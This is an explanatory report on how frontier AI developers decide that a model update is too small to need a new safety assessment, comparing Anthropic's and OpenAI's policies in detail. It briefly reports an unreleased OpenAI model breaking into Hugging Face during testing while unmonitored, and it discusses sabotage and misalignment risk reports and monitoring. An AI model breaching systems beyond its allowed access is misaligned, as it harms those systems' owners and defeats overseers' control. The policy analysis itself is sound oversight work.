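# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide that a model update is too small to reassess

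## How safety frameworks treat a model that keeps changing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop the Claude, GPT and Gemini families of general-purpose AI models. Each company publishes a safety framework, a policy on which severe risks it tests its models for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of danger. Typical risks are help with building biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic's policy took effect that September. Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

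Companies now change their models every few weeks, and fully assessing every change would be slow. The three companies therefore decide for themselves which changes need a new safety assessment. The reassessment threshold is the amount or kind of change that calls for one.

### How a model is made and then changed

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training software adjusts until the model predicts text well. The main training run, called pre-training, uses a huge body of text and other data. Pre-training is slow and expensive, so companies do it only occasionally. Engineers save the weights at intervals, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. A company may test or release several checkpoints of one model.

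In post-training, the next stage, people or other models grade the raw model's answers, and software rewards it for solving tasks in mathematics, programming or computer use. This shapes behaviour but can also add capabilities, and a company can keep doing it long after the first release. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs".

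Distillation and fine-tuning produce further versions of a model. In distillation, the developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model acquires much of the larger one's skill and is cheaper to run. In fine-tuning, the developer, or sometimes a customer, briefly trains a finished model further on narrow material, such as one firm's code. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, even though it looks like a minor change.

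A company can change what a model is able to do without changing its weights, for example by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Some frameworks include such connections in their definitions of danger. One of OpenAI's most serious biological thresholds, as METR's comparison quotes it, covers a model that someone can connect to laboratory equipment and that then completes the synthesis of a biological threat without human help. The same weights could therefore reach that threshold only once the right equipment is attached.

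A model can also change through its system settings. These include the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, the filters around it, and the effort level, which governs how long it works before answering. Google's Gemini 4 Neon launched with four effort levels. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, reports scores for two of them on GDP.pdf, one of the firm's tests of visual reasoning and presentation. Neon scored 33.4% at "high" and 28.0% at the top setting, "xhigh". An evaluator who tested only the top setting would have underestimated the model on that test.

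One product name covers a family of checkpoints, tool connections and settings, and the name is a poor guide to how much has changed. Neon got its own name although it scored only one point higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on Artificial Analysis' general index. OpenAI used the name Astra in September 2026 for a model it was preparing to release, and by mid-November it was also using the name for GPT-6.2 Astra.

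Versions also differ by where a company uses them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different precautions at each stage. Researchers first confine the model to sandboxes (sealed test environments). The company then tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely while staff use it. The company adds protections against misuse at scale when it releases the model publicly, though the model can do consequential work internally well before it has a public name.

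### Thresholds, safeguards and system cards

All three frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that call for stronger safeguards. To set a threshold, a company starts with a harm, describes a plausible path to it, identifies what a model would need to be able to do to make that path possible, and builds tests, called evaluations, to detect that ability. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimum set of capabilities a model must have to cause the severe harm in question.

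One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models at that level, Anthropic plans software classifiers that screen for dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users, attempts to break its own protections, and security controls on its systems.

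OpenAI has two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must also cover its development. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step.

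A model crossing a threshold does not always bind the company to a fixed response. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate the steps it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

Companies report the results to the public mainly in system cards or model cards, two names for similar documents that describe a model's testing, results and safeguards. Google DeepMind summarises its results in model cards and publishes them in full in separate safety reports. OpenAI has committed to publishing its findings with each frontier release. Anthropic issues system cards and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on all the models it has publicly deployed. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice also give the European AI Office a separate document called a Model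 Report.

The framework texts change often:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first in effect on 19 September 2023, has reached version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. That was the fifth version in under five months.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, but its Astra decision two weeks later still rested on the April 2025 text.
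- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published on 17 May 2024, is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

A quotation from any of them needs a version number and a date.

### The decision as a sequence

Self-certification means that the developer decides, without outside approval, that a change falls below its reassessment threshold. Anthropic's policy gives the company this decision with the words "we determine". Anyone classifying an update, or checking a company's classification, has to answer five questions, preferably in order.

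1. Has the model changed enough? The companies use different tests. Anthropic asks whether a model is significantly more capable. OpenAI asks whether a release is a "covered deployment", its term for a new or updated release to which its framework applies. Google DeepMind can run a short check, the material capability change assessment, to find out whether a new version needs the full one, the critical capability assessment.
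2. Compared with what? The earlier model or version on the other side of the comparison is the baseline. It could be last month's release, the last version that went through full testing, or the most capable model the company has assessed.
3. Who says so? At OpenAI, for instance, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership takes the final decision.
4. Which version did the company test? Post-training often continues while evaluators work, so the checkpoint they examined may differ from the one that customers receive.
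5. What does the company publish, and when? A full system card, a short addendum and silence are all possible.

The order matters because a mistake at the first step is hard to see later. If a company wrongly decides that an update is too small to reassess, there may be no new test results or card, and outsiders have little to check the decision against.

Some laws also set a threshold for model changes, often using the phrase "substantial modification" for a change large enough to renew a legal duty. The phrase has different meanings in different laws, and some leave it undefined. A company can therefore comply with its own framework and still have unmet obligations to a regulator.

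### The pace of releases in late 2026

Google released Gemini 4 Neon, Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November 2026. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as frontier-level intelligence for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. The day before, Artificial Analysis had published its results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

A single number does not settle whether an update is small. Neon gained one point on the general index but about three on the tester's index for coding agents. It also took about 40% less time per task than Carbon and cost about 17% less at standard prices. Whether speed and price count as a change in capability depends on the threat. They matter little if the danger is one expert answer to one question, but more if it is an attacker running thousands of automated attempts.

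Anthropic moved the other way at the end of that month. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI development should slow down enough to be safe. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also described a training delay, but Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters for updates, because a later pre-training run holds back the next generation but does not by itself stop Anthropic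 from post-training the Claude models already on sale or giving them new tools.

### The case for and against exempting small updates

The first practical reason for exemptions is that a serious assessment takes a long time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI gathered more evidence, ran more evaluations and reached its conclusion on 1 September, so settling that one question took at least two weeks. At Google's autumn pace, the next model would have been due by then. The written analysis is also long. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than sixty pages on misaligned models in high-stakes settings alone.

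Evaluators have to coax a model into showing its full ability, a process they call elicitation. A poorly elicited model looks weaker than it is, so a rushed test tends to err towards calling a model safe. Anthropic's first policy required testing every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy updates, the company admitted finishing one round three days late and said the delay had improved the tests. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be low. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness.

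This is good evidence against requiring assessments at short, fixed intervals, but weaker evidence for exempting small updates altogether, because a company can also do a partial assessment. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had built automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent releases, and that it would keep running slower expert-led studies to check that the automated ones measured the right things.

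The main argument against exemptions is that small changes add up. Anthropic's notion of effective compute makes their combined effect easy to calculate. It expresses an improvement in performance as the multiple of computing work in training that would have produced it. If a developer trains with three times the compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic gives ninefold as an example of a year's normal progress and 81-fold as an example of a year's progress at twice that pace.

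Suppose a company ships an update every month and the ninefold gain is spread evenly over the year. Each update then multiplies effective compute by about 1.2, which looks minor compared with the previous version. But the sixth update has three times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, and the eighth has more than four times. Anthropic's October 2024 rules called for a comprehensive assessment at four times the effective compute, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. If the gains came from post-training, the six-month limit would have required an assessment before the fourfold limit did. At 81-fold a year, the fourth update would already pass the fourfold limit, two months before the six-month limit applied. Version 3.4 contains neither limit.

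A small amount of further training could also make a model much more dangerous. Among the limitations in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

Developers can also misjudge their own models. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI then made detailed monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing. Self-certification depends on the same kind of judgement, although this mistake did not concern the classification of an update, and the people who make that judgement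 work for a company that wants to release its models. Anthropic concedes, in explaining why it publishes safety goals, that work on them can conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

One way to limit the accumulation is to assess every model on a schedule, however small the changes. Anthropic's Risk Reports now do something like this. Each covers all publicly deployed models, so an update that triggered nothing on release should be covered in the next report. But the coverage is uneven. Anthropic reserves the right to analyse similar models as a group, and in the August report's long section on misalignment, the models other than Mythos 5 and one identified only as "Model 2" share about a page. That is reasonable if the remaining models are weaker, but the exemption relied on the same judgement.

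## Applying Anthropic's test for a more capable model

From 2023 until early 2026, Anthropic set numerical thresholds, and a model that reached them had to go through a full round of testing. Since February 2026, it has instead promised to publish a risk analysis for any public release that is "significantly more capable". Anyone judging an Anthropic update therefore needs to know its release date first, because the policy in force on that day determines both the test and what happens if the model meets it.

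### The numerical triggers

Under version 1.0, in effect from 19 September 2023, Anthropic had to evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities at every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every three months. Its tests also had to include a safety buffer, so that they would detect danger while a model was still a sixfold rise in effective compute short of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly passed one round would be due for another after a fourfold rise, when it would still be a 1.5-fold rise short of that level.

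In version 2.0, on 15 October 2024, Anthropic turned the timetable into a question about each model. The procedure stands in full in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment, to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. A model could qualify in either of two ways:

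- It performed notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as a rise of at least four times in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment. The preliminary check applied to existing models as well as new ones. Anthropic counted better prompting and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps) towards the six months, so a model already on sale could become due for a comprehensive assessment without any change to its weights.

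For a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to map the likely routes to harm and test versions of the model without the safety training that might hide its abilities. It had to give its testers the resources of a realistic attacker and forecast how much the model's abilities would improve with further training before the next assessment. It aimed to finish within about a month. If it could not show that the model was far enough below a capability threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and strengthen its safeguards.

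Anthropic also compared each update with the last fully assessed model, so a series of small releases could not shift the baseline. This limited how much change could build up without another full assessment.

### Measuring effective compute

In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic bases effective compute on a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks. To calculate it, evaluators need to know how scores on the chosen tests rise with training compute. They can then work out how much more compute the baseline would have needed to match the new model's score.

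Suppose scores rise by five points with each doubling of compute. A fourfold increase is two doublings, so the trigger lies ten points above the baseline. A new model that scores eight points higher has about three times the effective compute, and Anthropic could release it without further testing.

The result depends heavily on which tests are used and how they are weighted. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted combination of datasets in areas such as coding and science. If the eight points in the example were the average of a four-point gain in coding and a twelve-point gain in biology, the model would stay below the trigger overall, even though the biology gain alone corresponds to more than a fivefold increase in effective compute. An evaluator worried about biological weapons would want to see the biology figure separately.

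Anthropic admitted in the same footnote that the best way to measure effective compute was "an open research question", and that it might replace its measure. Measurement was weakest for post-training, where Anthropic could not measure how much fine-tuning and better elicitation added, so it counted the time that had passed. Six months of light adjustments therefore counted the same as six months of intensive reinforcement learning.

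This makes the move from three months to six more important than it looks. Anthropic made the change to avoid rushed tests. Outside commentary on version 2.0, in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, raised a similar worry, that testing before deployment is costly, delays the release and gives companies a reason to rush.

The added risk from the longer interval depends on the pace of progress. At a ninefold annual gain, a model improves by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 3 in six. At an 81-fold annual gain, it improves by a factor of 3 in three months and 9 in six. If most of that gain came from post-training, which the compute measure did not capture well, a model could go well past the fourfold mark within six months.

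### Two point releases under the old rules

Anthropic applied the "notably more capable" standard to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. In an addendum to the Opus 4 system card, it concluded that the new model met neither of the standard's conditions relative to Opus 4, so the policy did not require a new comprehensive assessment. It ran automated risk evaluations anyway and described them as voluntary.

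Anthropic had released Opus 4 only in May, so the six-month condition could not yet apply and the classification depended on the fourfold test alone. The case was probably easy, since Opus 4.1 was a modest improvement released less than three months after its baseline. Outsiders had little information about the result, because Anthropic produced a Capability Report only for models that had gone through a full assessment. To check it, they would have needed Anthropic's estimate of effective compute and the tests behind it.

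Claude Opus 4.6 was also a point release, an update that changes the number after the decimal point, but Anthropic treated it very differently. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report, an analysis of how a model might undermine the company's work, for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". It published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Anthropic explained that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its capability thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Ruling this out had come to depend on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote the report to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

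The promise had a fixed baseline, Opus 4.5, but no number. Two weeks later Anthropic made a similar commitment part of its policy.

### Risk Reports and off-cycle updates

Anthropic dropped both numerical triggers and introduced regular Risk Reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. For each model in scope, a report must include evaluations of capabilities and alignment, a description of the safeguards, an estimate of the remaining risk and Anthropic's reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic published a report on 14 August 2026, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

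The old trigger determined whether Anthropic had to test a model, but the new one determines whether it has to publish an extra analysis between Risk Reports, which it calls an off-cycle update. Anthropic may include tests of a model in its system card whether or not the trigger is met.

Under Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company will publish a risk analysis when it publicly releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. The earlier analysis can be in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document.

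Anthropic does not define "significantly more capable". It gives no multiple of effective compute and no list of tests, and it no longer specifies that the gains must be in risk-relevant domains. It also does not promise to announce when it finds that a model is not significantly more capable. If Anthropic releases a model without an off-cycle analysis, readers cannot tell whether it compared the model carefully and found a small gain or barely compared it at all.

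A second rule covers models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all models already publicly analysed for them, it will publish an analysis within 30 days of the determination. Anthropic sets no deadline for deciding, so a model could be in heavy use for months beforehand.

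Anthropic's rule for internal models is based on risk, but its rule for public models is based on capability, so an update that made a public model more inclined to misbehave but no more capable would not meet the wording of the public rule. This could realistically happen. In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. According to *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The next Risk Report should cover any increase in a public model's tendency to misbehave, but only after a delay.

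A release that Anthropic considers insignificant could wait about seven months for its first Risk Report. Since version 3.4, each report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, which Anthropic says makes thorough reports easier to produce. A model released the day after that date can miss the report, and the next may not be published until six months later. Under version 3.0 the limit was six months, because each report covered every public model at the time of publication.

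### What the May 2026 revision changed

Version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, changed the baseline in Anthropic's rule for off-cycle updates, which Anthropic described as refining its approach. Anthropic listed no change to the rule in version 3.4, so the current wording dates from May.

| | Version 3.0 | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for a public model | The models in the most recent Risk Report | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, in any document |
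| Risks that count for an internal model | Risks at any capability threshold | High-stakes misalignment and automated research |
| Baseline for an internal model | Anthropic's public models | All models publicly analysed for those risks |
| Deadline for an internal model | 30 days after the determination | 30 days after the determination |

Suppose a Risk Report covers model A. Anthropic then releases B, which is slightly more capable than A, with a system card that analyses its risks. Later it releases C, which is significantly more capable than A but only slightly more capable than B. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would have compared C with A and published a discussion. Under the later wording, the baseline also includes B, so no discussion of C is required.

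This has a reasonable defence, because a separate analysis of C may add little if the public already has an analysis of B, and a model without any public analysis does not join the baseline. But that protection depends on the quality of the analysis of B. The literal wording lets a model join the baseline once Anthropic has analysed just one of the three risks. Under version 3.0, the baseline stayed fixed until the next Risk Report, whatever the system cards contained.

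The internal rule also changed substantially. The later off-cycle rule no longer counts the risk of chemical and biological weapons for internal models, as Version 3.0 did. This makes some sense, since far fewer people can use an internal model. Version 3.0 also tied the 30-day rule to the scope of Risk Reports, which automatically included any internal model that Anthropic used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. That use still puts a model into the next Risk Report, but the 30-day rule no longer refers to it directly.

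### Model 2 and Mythos 5.2

The August 2026 report was an early test of how Anthropic handles a stronger model that it uses only internally. Anthropic disclosed that it was heavily using Model 2, an unreleased successor to Claude Mythos 5, for coding, agent tasks and generating data. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement", smaller than the earlier leap to Mythos Preview.

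Anthropic's test for a more capable model leaves room for interpretation, because two of the company's measures give different pictures of Model 2. On CoBench, an internal set of 449 real research and engineering problems from its own work, Anthropic reported scores of 62.8% for Model 2, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. It estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%, so Model 2 closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and that level. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capability Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error.

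The older models also rank differently on the two measures, with Mythos 5 below Mythos Preview on CoBench but above it on the index. Whether Model 2 is a significant advance depends on which measure is used, and CoBench seems more relevant to the risk of automated AI research.

Anthropic can include models in a Risk Report voluntarily, without taking on further obligations, so Model 2's inclusion does not show that the company judged its risks to be significantly greater. Its inclusion does raise the baseline for later models, because Anthropic has now publicly analysed Model 2's risks. The rule will require an off-cycle analysis of a later public model only if that model is significantly more capable than both Model 2 and every earlier public model. Customers could therefore receive the largest improvement yet in a public Claude model without triggering an off-cycle analysis.

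Claude Mythos 5.2 was the next model in the series for which this mattered. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its system card, dated 9 November 2026. Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold for automated AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The public therefore got a judgement on one of the most serious risks, whether or not Anthropic considered the release significantly more capable than Model 2.

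The next day, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the same threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic treat the threshold as met when it either observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. This is awkward for anyone classifying updates, because a series of releases can give the company reason to declare a threshold met even when each release falls short on its own.

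### The lapses Anthropic admitted in 2024

When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, it published a list of cases in which it had not met the letter of the rules. It had finished a round of evaluations three days late, left out some basic elicitation techniques, and replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without first updating the policy. In one domain, it had also not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts.

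Anthropic judged the risk from all these lapses to be minimal, which is easy to believe of the three-day delay. The missing buffer is more worrying, because it was meant to make it safe to wait for the next evaluation. Without it, there was much less reason to trust the fourfold interval. Anthropic replied that capabilities were then improving smoothly with scale, but accepted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

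Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way of tracking compliance. In version 2.0 it dropped the sixfold requirement.

No version of the capability test would have caught a later failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, 吕 reported, an internal setting accidentally left about 50,000 outside contractors without the classifiers that block dangerous biological information. It affected around 133 million exchanges and also disabled the logging that might have revealed the fault. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse. The models had not become more capable, but their safeguards had changed a great deal for those users. Under version 3, Anthropic must discuss noteworthy changes to its safeguards in the next Risk Report, but it can only report changes it has discovered.

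### Judgement or numbers

The best argument for judgement is that the measurements no longer tracked capability well. By August 2026 Anthropic's most specific task-based tests were saturated, meaning that models scored so well that further improvement no longer showed. A fourfold trigger based on those tests would have classified almost any new model as a small update. Effective compute also left out much of post-training. Someone who weighs the tests against experience of using the model may well notice an advance that the formula misses.

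Numerical thresholds can also need repeated revision. In version 3.0, Anthropic defined its threshold for automated research as the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the pace of progress in version 3.1 and revised the threshold again in version 3.4, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

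*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by a participant in the original design, defends such revisions. It argues that people should judge each change on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is dishonourable, because companies will otherwise become afraid to admit mistakes. This is a fair point about how to treat a revision, but it is less help in determining whether the company has followed the revised rule.

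The critics have the better case on that question. Readers could catch the ambiguity in version 3.0 because Anthropic's wording was specific enough to examine. Likewise, admitting to being "three days late" means something only if there is a deadline. In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of version 2.0, one participant compared the old and new texts. The participant concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy on one warning threshold, but had either used a poor test or failed to explain why it thought the tasks were easy. The words "significantly more capable" are too vague for anyone to check in a similar way.

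Critics can overstate what has been lost. Anthropic never had to publish its effective compute estimates for small updates, so outsiders could not verify the fourfold test either. They could verify whether Anthropic kept to its schedule, and version 3 still has one, with Risk Reports every three to six months. The loss is in the period between reports, when the fixed baseline and the fourfold limit no longer apply. Version 3 also drops the old rule that if Anthropic was unsure whether a model was safely below a threshold, it had to assume that it was not. Anthropic has no matching rule for when it cannot tell whether a model is significantly more capable.

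Outside reviewers fill only part of the gap. Anthropic requires a full external review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also significantly redacted. The research institute GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes the first condition as a very high bar. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic briefs and consults alongside its board, can also request a review of all or part of a report, but Anthropic may keep that review private. METR's voluntary review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered one section and relied on the report alone.

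Anthropic could close much of the gap without bringing back a formula. In the Opus 4.1 addendum, it named the standard, the baseline and the result. Version 3.4 does not require a similar statement with each release, but publishing one that named the models compared and the deciding tests would let outsiders check the company's judgement against published scores.

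## Applying OpenAI's test for a covered deployment

OpenAI dropped its numerical trigger in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did. A model update now meets OpenAI's test if the new version could reach a capability threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards do not cover. A small improvement can therefore meet the test if the model was already close to the next threshold, while a large one may not if the model was far from it.

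### The 2023 rule

In the first, beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to evaluate its models "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This included whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

OpenAI's trigger, a doubling of effective compute, is tighter than the fourfold rise Anthropic used. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it doubles in just under four months and quadruples in about seven and a half. If it grows 81-fold a year, it doubles in less than two months. OpenAI set no time limit like Anthropic's, but its Preparedness team had to report to the company's leadership and board every month, which gave the company a regular chance to notice small changes adding up.

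OpenAI also did not specify which earlier model it would measure the doubling from, how it would calculate effective compute, or what made a breakthrough major, so an outsider could not have checked a particular update against the rule. But the rule did cover any noticeable improvement, however far the model was from a dangerous level. OpenAI removed that coverage in the next version.

### The scope of version 2

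The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment if it has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and no existing Safeguards Report addresses its risks. In a Safeguards Report, OpenAI lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. A separate Capabilities Report contains the test results.

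To classify an update, the classifier goes through OpenAI's three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each category, the classifier judges whether the updated model could plausibly reach the High or Critical level and, if so, whether a Safeguards Report already addresses the risks at that level. The update is a covered deployment if, in any category, the model could plausibly reach a level whose risks no report addresses. OpenAI does not attach a probability to "plausible".

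Persuasion used to be a fourth category. In 2023 its Critical level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped the category in version 2, so an update that made a model far more persuasive would not become a covered deployment for that reason. The company argued that persuasion calls for solutions across society and does not meet its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It instead handles the risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

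### The four examples and the footnote

OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments. One is every frontier model that it plans to release externally, such as o1 and o3. This example is harder to apply than it looks because OpenAI does not define "frontier". In April 2025, it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

Another example is any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself with tools) that substantially advances the capability frontier. This includes significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use.

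OpenAI also counts a significant change in how it deploys an existing model as a covered deployment, even if the model itself is the same, when the change means that the old Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies. Its examples include letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding significant new features.

Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, show how hard this can be to judge. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about them to the GPT-6 Astra system card on 29 September 2026. OpenAI described dots as built on existing model and agent capabilities, and on that description there was no new capability to test. But an agent that keeps working may get much further with a long cyberattack than the same model answering one request at a time. OpenAI calls this ability long-range autonomy and studies it as a Research Category,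 for which it has set no High or Critical threshold. Whether dots needed a new assessment therefore depended mainly on whether the existing reports had assumed shorter, more closely supervised tasks.

The last example matters most for small releases because it covers incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote narrows this example. Models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model that did not cross a High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run.

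The footnote makes sense for quantizing, which rarely gives a model new skills. It makes less sense for fine-tuning, which is often meant to improve a model at something. It is also unclear whether "safety measures" include tests or only safeguards. If they include tests, OpenAI could skip the tests that would give it a reason to think capability had risen.

The footnote's exemption now covers less than it did in 2025. In the GPT-5.6 system card from July 2026, OpenAI treated all three models in the family, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. In those two categories, the exemption would not cover a model distilled from any of them. None of the three reached High in self-improvement, so the exemption could still cover such a model there if OpenAI applies it to each category separately.

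### Scalable Evaluations and Deep Dives

OpenAI runs Scalable Evaluations on a covered model before deploying it. These are automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous ability, because OpenAI cannot safely test the ability itself. In biology, for instance, the questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each test in advance, which is a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold.

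OpenAI tries to test the model at its strongest, using the highest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in the real world, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

The results go into the Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a Deep Dive, a slower study that checks whether the automated tests are right. Deep Dives can involve experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies or independent evaluators.

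OpenAI made this division to keep up with its more frequent releases. It is a reasonable answer to the rushed testing that Anthropic ran into, because a company can run an automated suite on every update but not a laboratory study every few weeks.

The weakness is that automated tests become less informative over time, as happened with Astra in August 2026. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into complete attacks.

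On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it confirmed the level 25 days later. Most updates would never need that much work. However, Astra already has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the benchmark would not show any further improvement.

### Two consequences of the wording

The first consequence is that version 2, read literally, lets OpenAI classify an update on its engineers' expectations alone. This is an inference from the text, since OpenAI does not discuss it. Version 2 requires Scalable Evaluations for every covered model, but an incremental update is covered only if its capability has risen unexpectedly, and OpenAI cannot know that without measuring the update and comparing the result with a forecast. In practice OpenAI may well run these automated evaluations first,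 which would solve the problem, but version 2 does not commit it to do so.

The word "unexpectedly" also creates an odd gap, because the example leaves out an incremental update that became much more capable, as OpenAI intended. Such an update would still be a covered deployment under the general rule if it could plausibly reach a new threshold, and OpenAI would probably call it a frontier model. Any classification should therefore start with the general rule and treat the examples as illustrations.

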